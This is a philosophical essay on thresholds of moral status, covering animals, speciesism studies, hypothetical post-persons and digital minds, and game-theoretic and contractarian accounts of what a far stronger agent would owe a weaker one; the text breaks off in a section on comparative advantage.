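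Kant excludes animals because he thinks duties hold only among beings who can make moral laws together. Korsgaard replies that a law can protect those who had no part in making it, as a country's law against murder protects visiting foreigners. She argues that when people decide their own pain matters, they value themselves as creatures that can suffer, not only as reasoners, and that this commits them to valuing the same good in other animals. She also distinguishes intelligence, the ability to learn how the world works and use that knowledge, from reason, the ability to ask whether one's motives justify one's actions. An animal could therefore be very intelligent without being a moral agent, and its pain would still matter.

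A sceptic might claim to value freedom from pain only for rational beings. Garthoff quotes Korsgaard's answer, which draws on a suggestion by Allan Gibbard. Korsgaard asks the sceptic to imagine being about to lose all rationality, but able to decide now whether they will be tortured afterwards. Hardly anyone would be indifferent. The case resembles Huemer's example of the patient without anaesthetic, and it is good evidence that pain matters even in beings that cannot reason. The sceptic could still say that people care about this future pain only because it is their own.

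Garthoff abandons the claim that all value depends on reason, so that consciousness alone gives a being moral standing and rationality gives it a higher standing. Cholbi also treats animal welfare as good in itself. On this view, people must make it one of their ends but need not do everything that would promote it, and they may weigh one animal's gains against another's losses in ways that Kantians forbid among persons. Fix sets the lower threshold for moral standing at having a will, or the capacity to act. On Fix's account, shutting a person and a cat in a closet all day without food or water wrongs both, because it interferes with the life each is trying to lead. All three accounts include animals in morality while keeping a special relation among rational beings.

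### How people assign moral worth

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people prioritize humans because of their mental capacities or because of their species, in six studies with 2,217 participants. Most participants prioritized humans even when the animals had equal or more advanced mental capacities. Participants also gave more weight to individuals with greater mental capacity when other things were equal, but capacity mattered more to them when they compared animals than when they compared humans.

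This pattern resembles a hybrid view in which status is roughly equal above the line and graded below it, except that the line depends on species. Many participants also thought that all individuals, not only humans, should favour their own species. Others thought humans were more valuable in absolute terms.

In *The moral standing of animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) found that people value some species less than others even after accounting for beliefs about the animals' intelligence and sentience. This tendency also predicted what participants ate and how much money and time they gave to help animals.

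Children distinguish less sharply than adults between the value of human and animal lives. In two studies with 622 participants, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine to choose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs over one human. Almost all adults would save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. In *Becoming speciesist*, Caviola and Wilks (2025) give two possible explanations, that children care less than adults about species or that they care less about differences in cognitive capacity. The dilemmas can't show which is right, because dogs and pigs differ from humans in both species and cognitive capacity.

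People also apply different rules to humans and animals. *Speciesism in everyday language* reports that people are more reluctant to sacrifice one human to save several humans than to sacrifice one dog, chimpanzee or pig to save several of its kind. This is close to the position Nozick called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people".

The experiments show that most people do not apply a pure capacity threshold, so its defenders cannot claim to describe ordinary morality. However, answers to imaginary dilemmas may not match what people would do, and a common belief may be mistaken. How far the findings count against a pure threshold depends on how much weight moral convictions deserve. Singer gives such convictions no authority by default, while Kittay treats some convictions about disabled people as more certain than any argument against them.

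### What beings below the line are owed

A threshold principle is incomplete without an account of how to treat those who fall below the threshold. Kant held that nobody owes them anything directly. If infants fall below the line, his view implies that torturing an infant does not wrong the infant, which is a strong reason to reject it.

A more plausible answer is that beings below the line are owed lesser consideration. The reasons to protect them may be weaker, so that there is a strong reason not to kill a dog but only a slight one not to kill a fish. There may also be fewer reasons. For example, people might have a duty not to cause a chicken pain but no duty not to kill it. Anyone who harms a being with even the lowest status needs a justification, whereas nobody needs one for cutting a fingernail.

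The remaining answer is to protect beings below the line for other reasons, such as family ties or the risk of misjudging their abilities. Supporters of a demanding line can also give these beings some moral consideration, though less than those above it. An infant and a dog might then have the same moral status, but humans would still have much stronger reasons to protect the infant.

The combination works well among humans but gives much less protection against an outsider such as C. Most of the additional reasons would not apply to C, because it has no human relatives and might measure capacities without error. If C accepted a threshold principle but put the line at 20, A, with a capacity of 10, would be in the infant's position, and A's safety would depend on how much consideration C's principle gave to beings below the line.

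## Whether there could be a higher line above persons

C could also accept the line at 8 and add another at 1,000. A and B would then be persons, C would be a post-person, and A would stand to C much as a cow stands to a human. A threshold therefore protects the beings just above it from stronger agents only if there is no higher threshold, or if little depends on crossing the higher one.

Martin argued that the superior aliens may not eat humans because both are persons. If a higher line separated humans from the aliens, the aliens could use his defence of eating cows to justify eating humans. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) makes a similar comparison. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from one human even if it then killed five sheep. Beings as far above humans as humans are above sheep might feel entitled to sacrifice many humans to save one of their own,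 or to experiment on humans.

### Buchanan and DeGrazia

Buchanan's *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) set out the view that no moral status is higher than that of persons. His moral equality assumption holds that everyone who has the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. On this view, someone who became far better at practical reasoning or at holding others to account would be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status. Buchanan did not call a higher status impossible, and he warned against mistaking a failure to imagine one for proof that the idea is incoherent. But he found the idea unconvincing until somebody could describe the higher threshold.

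In 2012, DeGrazia described post-persons, who descend from humans through many rounds of genetic enhancement. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, judge as well under stress as at leisure, almost never suffer from weakness of will, and foresee the consequences of their choices far better than humans do. DeGrazia claimed that they would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above persons as persons have for ranking themselves above animals. Anyone who draws a line between animals and persons should therefore be ready to draw another between persons and post-persons. DeGrazia was tentatively inclined to draw neither line and to give all sentient beings the same moral status.

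His argument relies on accountability coming in degrees. People expect a well-trained dog to come when called and a small child not to hit others, so both seem slightly accountable. If humans deny dogs full status because dogs have so little capacity for accountability, post-persons could deny humans full status for the same reason, since human moral reasoning is haphazard compared with theirs.

Buchanan replied that such beings would be more admirable than humans but would not have a higher status. On his view, even the most intelligent dog cannot be accountable for reasons. Others must reason with a being that has this capacity and not simply manipulate it, and Buchanan could not see how having more of the capacity would matter as much as having it at all. He also argued that status either keeps rising with accountability, in which case ordinary persons are not equals, or rises only at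 a further line, in which case DeGrazia must say where that line is.

Asking exactly where the higher line falls is a weak objection, because nobody has precisely located the line between animals and persons either. Buchanan has a better objection, based on what a being gains at each line. At the lower line, it becomes able to understand a complaint and answer it, whereas DeGrazia's post-persons only do what humans can already do, much more reliably. That reliability is a reason to admire and trust them, but not obviously a reason to sacrifice others for them.

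Children are a harder case for Buchanan than dogs because they become accountable gradually. If a toddler's slight accountability is not enough for full status, DeGrazia can ask why an adult's should be enough by post-human standards. Buchanan can answer that adults participate fully in the exchange of reasons, at least as long as humans and post-persons can understand each other.

Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, objected that DeGrazia's comparison presupposes that the moral equality assumption is false and gives no reason to reject it. If all persons have equal moral status, enhanced persons cannot have a higher status than other persons, but the assumption does not cover animals that are not persons. Wilson's objection defends the assumption without proving it, so someone who already doubts that personhood is the highest threshold can still find DeGrazia's comparison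 troubling.

### Agar's inductive argument

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar argues that post-persons are possible and that humans should avoid creating them. He distinguishes two kinds of threshold. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in capacity affects status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference, but very large ones might. For example, a school that teaches Spanish may put students of varying ability in one intermediate class and still have an advanced class above it. The equal status of all ordinary humans is therefore no evidence against a higher threshold, since their capacities may differ too little to affect their status.

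A higher status would also have to add something to the very strong protection persons already have. Agar adopts McMahan's answer that this protection comes in degrees. Even if saving a thousand people could justify killing one person, it might not justify killing one post-person.

Buchanan objects that nobody can describe what would qualify a being for a moral status higher than that of persons. Agar thinks we should expect this, because if the qualifying capacity is cognitive, beings who lack it cannot properly understand it. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of proof in arithmetic, can reproduce the main steps of the proof. Similarly, anyone who really understood the reasoning of a post-person, a being with the higher status, could do some of it and would already be a post-person, though perhaps a less capable one.

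*The perils of post-persons*, a largely sympathetic commentary, argues that post-persons are easier to conceive of than Agar suggests. People can often learn what an ability achieves without having it. Someone who cannot follow Gödel's proof can still learn what it established and why mathematicians care. Humans might likewise learn what a post-person's special ability is for, and ask why it should affect who may be killed.

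Agar would instead defer to the sincere judgement of cognitively superior beings, just as he accepts from mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1. But other mathematicians can check a proof, and sincere beings can still be biased in their own favour. Since no post-persons exist to consult, Agar also has to predict what they would conclude. He does this by induction:

1. Rocks have no moral status, sentient nonpersons such as sheep have some, and persons have more.
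2. Practical reasoning has no upper limit. A speaker could in principle know everything there is to know about English, but a reasoner could always improve.
3. Since three statuses lie within the small range of mental powers that humans know, at least one more probably lies in the vast range above it.

Agar compares this with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which extrapolates from a single inhabited planet, and considers his argument stronger because it starts from three cases. But philosophers disagree about how many moral statuses there are, whereas astronomers agree that the Earth is inhabited. Singer gives equal consideration to the interests of all sentient beings, while Kagan conjectures that there are about six levels. Someone who draws a single line at sentience has few cases from which to extrapolate a higher status.

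The known steps in moral status also involve new abilities. Sheep, unlike rocks, can feel, and persons, unlike sheep, can answer a complaint. Agar places sheep and toads in the same category, although sheep presumably have much greater mental powers. This pattern gives some support to the idea that another new ability of similar importance would bring another status, but much less to the idea that better practical reasoning would, however great the improvement. Even if a capacity has no upper limit, new statuses need not keep appearing as it increases, just as people keep ageing after the law has stopped granting them new powers at particular birthdays.

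Induction from three disputed cases therefore makes a higher status worth taking seriously, but not probable. The fact that we know of no higher status is also only weak evidence against one, since humans have met no beings that could have it and have an obvious motive to believe that their own status is the highest.

### Whether new arrivals could demote persons

Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, defends a stronger claim than DeGrazia or Agar. Terrill argues that theories which base status on respect for rational capacities are committed in principle to ranking post-persons above ordinary persons. For the sake of argument, Terrill grants Buchanan that full moral status is the highest there is. Post-persons then cannot rise above it, so ordinary persons must fall below it:

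1. Beings with sophisticated cognitive capacities have full moral status, and beings with only rudimentary ones have partial status.
2. Post-persons would have sophisticated capacities.
3. If post-persons exist, the capacities of ordinary persons are rudimentary.
4. So if post-persons exist, they have full status and ordinary persons have partial status.

Step 3 is the weak point. A's mind doesn't change when C comes into existence, so if A could answer a complaint before, it still can. Terrill treats "sophisticated" as a comparative word like "tall", but Buchanan's criterion is more like "over two metres tall", which doesn't depend on anyone else's height. On Terrill's reading, a being can lose its status because another being comes into existence, which abandons the idea that a being's status depends on what it is like.

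Terrill also defines post-persons as enhanced persons with a higher status. Buchanan could accept that such beings would by definition outrank humans, but deny that any amount of enhancement would produce one. Terrill anticipates this complaint and answers that the commitment comes from the theory's own principles, because respect requires recognising the worth of more sophisticated capacities. Ignoring those capacities would be like treating a brilliant mathematician as someone who did not know basic arithmetic. But people can recognise a mathematician's brilliance without giving the mathematician a stronger right not to be killed.

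Agar also thinks that creating post-persons could weaken the protection of persons. Researchers are not permitted to perform lethal experiments on people, even when the medical benefits would be great. This might be because people can reason practically, in which case post-persons would change nothing. Or it might be because people have the highest status of anyone involved, in which case they would lose this protection once post-persons existed. Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits a wider pattern of sacrificing things with lower status for those with higher status, as when people feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys to treat human diseases. However, carrots and monkeys also lack the practical reason that Kantians think protects people, so the first explanation fits the pattern equally well.

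### Three routes to a superhuman standing

In the essay *Superhuman Moral Standing* (7 May 2026), Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might come to matter more than a human.

One way a being could rank above persons is to have much more of something that already matters, such as the capacity for pleasure and pain, rationality, or the ability to flourish in friendship, work and play. Which beings would qualify depends on which of these a theory of moral status values. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a hypothetical entity that is capable of vast rational achievements but has no emotion, and a planet-sized one that feels the equivalent of 10³⁰ human orgasms every second but cannot think. A theory based on reason might rank only the first above humans, and a theory based on pleasure only the second.

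Schwitzgebel doubts that having more of a known capacity would be enough to give superhumans a higher moral status than persons. People do not give others extra moral consideration for feeling joy and suffering more intensely, or for being more rational or productive, so superhumans might be further above the same threshold. To gain a higher status, they would need so much of the capacity that it amounted to a difference in kind. Alternatively, they might have equal formal status but deserve greater weight in practice.

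A being could also have a higher moral status than persons because it has an entirely new capacity. A sea turtle will never understand cryptocurrency, and there may be things that humans are equally unable to conceive of. If turtles matter because they have some capacity X, and humans matter more because they have X and Y, other beings might matter even more because they also have an unknown Z. This possibility fits the inductive argument better than Agar's appeal to improved practical reason does. People who think that only one capacity matters can reject it, but those who think that several matter have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all.

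A higher line above persons is hard to rule out, but it would also be hard to apply. If C said that it had Z, A could not check, and C would have something to gain by saying so. Even if C had Z, A would still have X and Y and whatever moral claims they give. Z might give C priority for rescue if both were drowning without making it permissible for C to use A as a tool.

A being might also count for more than one person without having superior abilities. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster", an AI person that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. Suppose a rescuer can save either the monster, while it is divided, or ten humans. The rescuer should save the monster if every copy counts as a person, but the humans if the monster counts once. If the monster knew that the rescuer counted copies, it could divide just before an emergency and merge afterwards. There may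 be no correct number of persons to count, and Schwitzgebel suggests treating the monster as one person for some purposes and giving it more weight for others. A very large mind with overlapping parts raises a similar question, because its total activity might match that of several humans even though the mind does not divide into separate individuals.

Schwitzgebel (2026) points out in *Strange Intelligence* that theories of individual rights need stable persons who can be counted. Threshold principles need them too, because "everyone above the line counts equally" gives no guidance until we know how many individuals are above it. If an agent can be copied, each copy might be no more intelligent than A, yet together the copies could outweigh A in every conflict.

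### Higher status and larger claims

A being can have stronger claims than a person without having a higher moral status. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a super-patient if it has superhuman moral status, so that its interests count for more than the same interests in a person.

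Suppose the moral weight of a benefit is the recipient's status multiplied by the gain in welfare. A human with a status of 1 gains one unit of welfare from a dose of medicine, so the benefit has a weight of 1. A super-beneficiary with the same status gains ten units from the dose, and a super-patient with ten times the status gains one unit, so the benefit to each has a weight of 10. If there is only one dose and the aim is to do the most good, either of them would get it ahead of the human.

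The two cases differ when the stakes are equal. If a human and a super-beneficiary each have a headache that lowers their well-being by one unit, neither has the stronger claim to relief. The same headache in the super-patient would count ten times as much as the human's. Because the human and the super-beneficiary have equal status, the human can also appeal to fairness. The table shows three ways to divide 100 doses between them, assuming that every dose brings the same gain.

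| Rule | Doses for the human | Doses for the super-beneficiary | Total welfare gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total welfare | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Equal doses | 50 | 50 | 550 |
| Equal gains in welfare | About 91 | About 9 | About 182 |

All three rules treat the recipients as equal in status, yet the human's share of the medicine ranges from none to nine-tenths. A recipient with lower status would find it harder to insist on either of the last two rules, because both assume that the recipients are owed equal treatment.

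Shulman and Bostrom warn that rejecting utilitarianism would not fully protect humans. Even if nobody violated anyone's rights, super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims to state aid and natural resources, which would leave less for humans. DeGrazia's proposal to abolish levels of status would not prevent this, since post-persons might have more and stronger interests than humans. Full moral status would protect humans' lives, but it would not by itself guarantee them a share of scarce goods.

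Large numbers of digital minds can have the same effect. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating individuals who outweigh a human with groups that do so. The criticism is fair, because a limit on how many minds anyone may create could prevent groups from outweighing a human without preventing individual minds from doing so. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey, asked experts what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. Participants thought that such minds would need breakthroughs that were unlikely to come so soon.

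### Whether creating post-persons would harm humans

Agar argues that creating post-persons would be bad for humans even if post-persons treated them exactly as morality requires. Emergencies that justify sacrificing someone to prevent a catastrophe are rare, but what Agar calls supreme opportunities, in which the sacrifice would bring a great benefit, are much more common. People already treat medical research on monkeys as such an opportunity, and humans might be ideal subjects for research into post-persons' diseases because the two would share ancestry.

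Agar doubts that humans would receive enough in return for being sacrificed to benefit post-persons. Monkeys contribute to research on Parkinson's disease, but doctors would treat every human patient before giving an expensive new therapy to a monkey. Humans could not complain about post-persons who justifiably sacrificed them, but they could complain about whoever created the post-persons. Nobody is obliged to create beings with such great needs, so Agar concludes that people should avoid creating them.

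The philosopher Ingmar Persson accused Agar of bias towards ordinary humans. He argued that if the sacrifices were morally right, there could be no moral objection to them, and creating post-persons would be good, other things being equal. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* reports Agar's answer that justice puts the interests of the worst off first, and that humans would be the worst off in a mixed society. Agar is right that a permissible harm is still a harm to its victim. But animals are also worse off than humans, and could have made the same complaint about the creation of humans.

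In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) thinks that Buchanan failed to answer these worries but offers another reply. Ordinary humans might lose some of their immunity to being permissibly harmed, but the overall distribution of immunity need not become worse. For example, if half of humanity became post-persons, that half might gain as much protection as the other half lost. This reply is aimed at someone judging the whole population impartially, and does little to reassure those who lose protection.

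*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas 2015) describes a less violent harm to ordinary humans, which is exclusion from political institutions. Adults run institutions that are too complex for children and some people with cognitive disabilities to take part in, and enhanced beings might similarly have a right to introduce arrangements that excluded ordinary humans. This could happen without any difference in moral status, since children are excluded now even though they have full status on the ordinary view. Douglas does not think such harms are a conclusive reason against enhancement, because enhancement might also help people deal with pandemics and climate change. Forgoing enhancement therefore carries serious risks too, and a rule against every policy with a serious risk would also forbid that.

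Buchanan was more hopeful, because beings with far better moral judgement might solve many human problems and respect people's attachment to governing themselves. Losing the top position might then leave humans better off overall. But Agar already grants that post-persons would act well. He worries that morality might allow higher beings to sacrifice lower ones for great benefits. If it does, the moral excellence of post-persons would not guarantee human safety. They might be generous enough not to make such sacrifices, but humans could not demand this as a right.

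Terrill suggests strengthening the protections of partial moral status now, which would help animals today and humans later. One model is Mary Anne Warren's principle that nobody may kill or hurt sentient beings unless there is no other feasible way to further the goals of beings with a stronger status. That exception would permit many of the experiments Agar fears. To keep humans safe, the protection would have to hold even when post-persons had no other way to achieve their goals.

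Uncertainty about status could also put humans at a disadvantage. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* considers a rescuer who can save either a human or a cognitively superior post-human and doesn't know whether the post-human has a higher status. According to the chapter, the rescuer should save the post-human, because that is permissible even if the two are equals, whereas saving the human could be wrong if the post-human's status is higher.

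The argument does not account for what happens when every rescuer follows this advice. If humans and post-humans are equals, rescuers will always save the post-humans and let the humans die, whereas tossing a coin would give each the same chance. The conclusion also holds however unlikely the higher status is, so a one-in-a-million chance that C outranked A would be enough for every rescuer to let A drown.

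## What self-interest alone gives the weaker party

Suppose C does not care about anyone's moral status and will follow a rule protecting A only if doing so serves C's own interests. The treatment A can expect then depends less on what kind of mind A has than on what A can do to C or for C.

### Rough equality in Hobbes and Hume

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), started from the claim that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining forces with others in the same danger. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in practical wisdom, and offered as evidence that nearly everyone is content with their share. Because anyone can kill anyone, nobody is safe without rules. Each person therefore has reason to give up the right to do as they please, so long as others do the same. Hobbes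 added that people give up a right only to get some good for themselves.

On this reasoning, C has no motive to make peace with an agent that cannot endanger it. Plots fail against an agent that detects all of them, and a thousand agents like A may be no more dangerous to C than one. Hobbes accepted this implication in the case of God, whose right to rule he derived from irresistible power.

Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of the 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, described a case much closer to that of A and C. He imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so weak in body and mind that they could not resist, and could never make humans "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could own nothing, since they would have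 to hand over whatever humans wanted. He reasoned that rules of justice exist because they are useful, and that they serve no purpose where everyone has more than enough, where most people will starve whatever they do, or for a party that suffers no inconvenience from ignoring them.

A threshold view based on reason would give these creatures full moral status. *Hume on Resentment* points out that they can obey orders, give up possessions and resent their inferior position, so they have something close to social relations with their masters. They fall outside justice only because their resentment is harmless.

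Hume thought humans stood in this relation to animals. He also wrote that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians had "tempted us to imagine" the same relation with them, and to throw off even the restraints of humanity. He added that men in many nations had reduced women to a similar slavery, but that women could commonly break up the men's "confederacy" by winning men over. The strong can therefore overestimate their advantage, and they may need to stay united to keep it. If C measures its advantage accurately, A can only hope that there are several agents like C and that they quarrel.

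### Contracts for mutual advantage

Gauthier, in *Morals by agreement*, built mutual-advantage contractarianism on similar foundations, starting from the fact that everyone often does worse when each person directly pursues their own interest. Moore, in *Gauthier's contractarian morality*, explains that this approach is attractive because, if moral rules further people's interests, it is easy to say why people should obey them.

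Gauthier also argued that rational agents would become disposed to keep their agreements even when they could profit by breaking them. This helps A only if C has a reason to make an agreement with A in the first place, because even a perfectly trustworthy C could owe A nothing if they have no agreement.

In *Applied ethics*, Eggers argues that a contract theory of morality need not exclude beings that cannot expressly consent, such as animals, fetuses and perhaps small children and comatose patients, because the agreement in modern theories such as Gauthier's is purely hypothetical. Whether someone is included depends on whether the other parties would gain by it. Gauthier accepted that his theory leaves out animals and people with severe congenital impairments because the others would not gain by including them. He forbade bargainers to improve their position by worsening that of their future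 partners, but this protects only those with whom they expect to cooperate.

Other contract theories give A more protection. *Contractualism on animals*, a set of lecture notes, begins with the natural thought that a contract among rational agents would give basic rights to all and only rational agents, which would include A. The result differs because Rawls's contractors, unlike Gauthier's, do not know their own talents, so each must allow for turning out to be the weaker party.

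*Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (Buchanan, 1990) describes the underlying disagreement as one between two views of justice. On the reciprocity view, only those who can contribute to a cooperative arrangement have claims of justice against its members. On the subject-centred view, individuals have basic claims because of their needs or nature, whether or not they can help or harm anyone. Threshold principles of moral status are subject-centred. Under pure reciprocity, C would do A no injustice by torturing it for amusement, which is a strong reason to deny that reciprocity is the whole of justice, but not a reason to expect C to behave better.

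Buchanan also points out that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how others organise cooperation. A person who cannot read may be a valuable worker on a farm but unemployable in an office. If C reorganised production so that every task had to be done in less than a millisecond, A would no longer be able to contribute, even though A itself had not changed. A theory that grants claims only to contributors gives A no grounds for objecting to the reorganisation.

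### How much the future has to matter

Even a selfish agent may refrain from exploiting another if it can gain more later by doing so, and game theory shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose A and C interact over several rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or defect. C gets 5 if it defects while A cooperates, 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If there were only one round, C would defect even if A cooperated.

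If the dealings continue, A can cooperate until C exploits it and then remain hostile for good. Game theorists call this strategy Grim. Let w be the weight that C gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It is below 1 if C is impatient or if there may be no next round. C's two options are then worth:

Cooperate throughout: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

Exploit A once and face hostility afterwards: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

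Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which means that w must be at least 0.5. The general condition is:

w ≥ (payoff from exploiting − payoff from cooperating) / (payoff from exploiting − payoff under hostility)

The payoff under hostility shows how much damage A can do. The table varies only this payoff and keeps the other two at 5 and 3. Its last column treats w as the probability of another round.

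| C's payoff per round once A is hostile | Smallest weight that sustains cooperation | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 | None below 1 | No finite number |
| 5 | None | No finite number |

If A can reduce C's payoff only from 3 to 2.9, C must care about the next round almost as much as about the present one. If A's hostility doesn't reduce C's payoff at all, no weight below 1 on the next round will keep C from exploiting A, because C gains now and loses nothing later. The bottom row is Hume's case, in which the strong keep taking what they want however much the weak resent it.

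Intelligence matters to the condition only indirectly, because a more capable agent is usually harder to hurt and less dependent on others.

A very capable agent might also live long and plan far ahead, which would make a weight of 0.95 easy to reach. But its power may also be growing. Suppose both agents know that after a certain date A will no longer be able to hurt C. C will exploit A from then on whatever has happened before, so in the last round before that date neither has any future cooperation to protect. Both therefore turn hostile in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round. Uncertainty about the date can prevent this.

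Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since two agents that expect hostility from each other have no reason to stop being hostile. The terms of cooperation may also be unfair. Suppose A gets 3 when both cooperate, 1 when both are hostile and 0 when C exploits it. C could insist on exploiting A in every other round and cooperating in the rest. A would then average 1.5 per round and C would average 4. A patient A would accept this because permanent hostility would give it only 1 per round.

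### Experiments with unequal players

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied how inequality affects this kind of cooperation. In their game, each player receives an endowment of tokens in every round and decides what fraction to put into a common fund. The rules multiply each contribution by the contributor's productivity and divide the fund equally. With two players, player i receives:

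uᵢ = ½(r₁e₁x₁ + r₂e₂x₂) + (1 − xᵢ)eᵢ

Here e is a player's endowment, r is productivity and x is the fraction contributed. Productivity lies between 1 and 2, so each token contributed increases the total but returns less than a token to its contributor. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing in a single round.

Hauser and colleagues proved that full cooperation is feasible in the repeated game exactly when Grim is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by departing from it. With two players, this requires that each player i, with partner j, satisfies:

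w·rⱼ·eⱼ ≥ (2 − rᵢ)·eᵢ

The left side reflects what i would lose if its partner stopped contributing, and the right side what i saves by withholding its own contribution. If both players have a productivity of 1.6, full cooperation is possible only if the richer one has at most four times the poorer one's endowment, however patient they are. If the richer player's productivity is 1.9 and the poorer one's is 1.3, the limit rises to 13 times, because a more productive player loses less on each unit contributed. For any fixed productivities below 2, full cooperation becomes impossible if endowments are unequal enough.

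The experiment had 436 participants, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and placed in pairs, 203 of which finished. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, with a 50 per cent chance of continuing after the 20th round and each later one. The two players' endowments always added up to 100 tokens. The weights in the table follow from the condition above. The surplus is the number of tokens per round that cooperation added to the endowments.

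| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Smallest weight for full cooperation | Share of tokens contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4 |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8 |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1 |
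| Richer player less productive | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | None below 1 | 45.5% | 23.1 |

Hauser and colleagues report that unequal endowments reduced cooperation when the players were equally productive, but not when the richer player was also more productive. In that second case, the poorer player started each round with 25 tokens and ended it with an average of 70.8, so the weaker party does not always fare badly. When the richer player was less productive, the rich contributed only 39.7 per cent of their tokens and the poor 62.9 per cent.

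In that last treatment, the richer players often matched the number of tokens their partner gave, not the proportion. Selfish players could sustain this, since the same condition applies with contributions in place of endowments. So the finding that extreme inequality prevents cooperation applies only to full contributions by both sides. The stronger party can still cooperate on a scale that suits the weaker one. For C, that might mean putting a tiny part of its resources into dealings with A and keeping the rest out of A's reach.

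The weaker party is also in a better position in this game than in Hume's example. The richer player had only three times as many tokens as the poorer one, the rules divided the fund equally, and nobody could steal. The participants were all human, and a sense of fairness may have raised contributions.

Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, asked how a group should divide its endowments if its members differ in productivity. The division that keeps cooperation stable at the lowest w gives larger endowments to more productive members. The division that produces the most wealth is even more unequal, and can leave the least productive member with no endowment. In one example, three players had productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1. When simulated players learned by trial and error, the group did best if the first had 65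 per cent of the endowment, the second 35 per cent and the third nothing. The least productive player still received a third of the fund, but only because the rules required it. If the other two could change the rules, self-interest would give them no reason to keep paying the third.

People do not always exploit such advantages. Wang (2023) studied how unequal players coordinate when a group earns a reward only if its contributions reach a target. Many ways of dividing the contributions would have been stable, but participants favoured the one in which everyone gave the same proportion of what they had.

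### Widening the contract

Some contractarians think that a contract for mutual advantage can protect even those with no leverage of their own. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Andrew I. Cohen argues that contractarianism covers more beings than Gauthier and his critics supposed. On his account, it can give some beings more moral standing than others, while still giving persons equal standing in certain respects and many animals enough standing to require decent treatment. A would be better off under this view than if it were excluded, but might still have less standing than C.

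In earlier work, Cohen argued that animals can acquire their standing through people who care about them. Suppose many people love dogs and refuse to join any agreement that lets others torture dogs. People indifferent to dogs then have a reason to accept a ban, because they want the dog lovers' cooperation. Cohen holds that the resulting duties can be owed to the animals themselves, even though the animals did nothing to secure them. Similarly, a trust fund can give a child claims that the child never negotiated.

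Gauthier's own theory rules out this route because his bargainers are what Moore calls "non-tuist", meaning they take no interest in the interests of those they deal with. Dropping that assumption makes the theory more realistic, but it allows people to bargain out of hatred as well as affection, so those who enjoyed seeing dogs suffer could bargain for that too. The protection also depends on the carers' strength. If B cares about A and C needs B's help, C may leave A alone to keep B's goodwill, but B's concern makes no difference if C needs neither of them.

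Peter Vanderschraaf's *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011) argues, without relying on affection, that a system of mutual advantage can benefit people who don't contribute to it, although critics often assume otherwise. The rules must leave those who follow them better off than they would be without rules, but they may still require contributors to help people who can give nothing back, and may cut off any contributor who refuses.

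For example, suppose C can gain 1 unit a round by exploiting A and 2 units a round by cooperating with other strong agents. The others stop cooperating with anyone who exploits A. If C exploits A, it gains 1 unit in the first round and then loses a net 1 unit in each later round. C therefore does at least as well by leaving A alone if w is at least 0.5, even though A has no power.

However, the strong could equally well follow a rule that ignored A. Each would then keep the 2 units from cooperation and gain another by exploiting A, so a selfish group would prefer that rule if its members could agree to change. Vanderschraaf shows that a society built on mutual advantage can protect the vulnerable, but not that it must. His argument also requires several strong agents that depend on one another, because a C without peers has no other strong agent to stop cooperating with it if it exploits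 A.

### Comparative advantage

A may also have something to sell, even if C is better than A at everything. Suppose both agents can spend their time on calculations or on repairs:

| | Calculations per hour | Repairs per hour | Calculations given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

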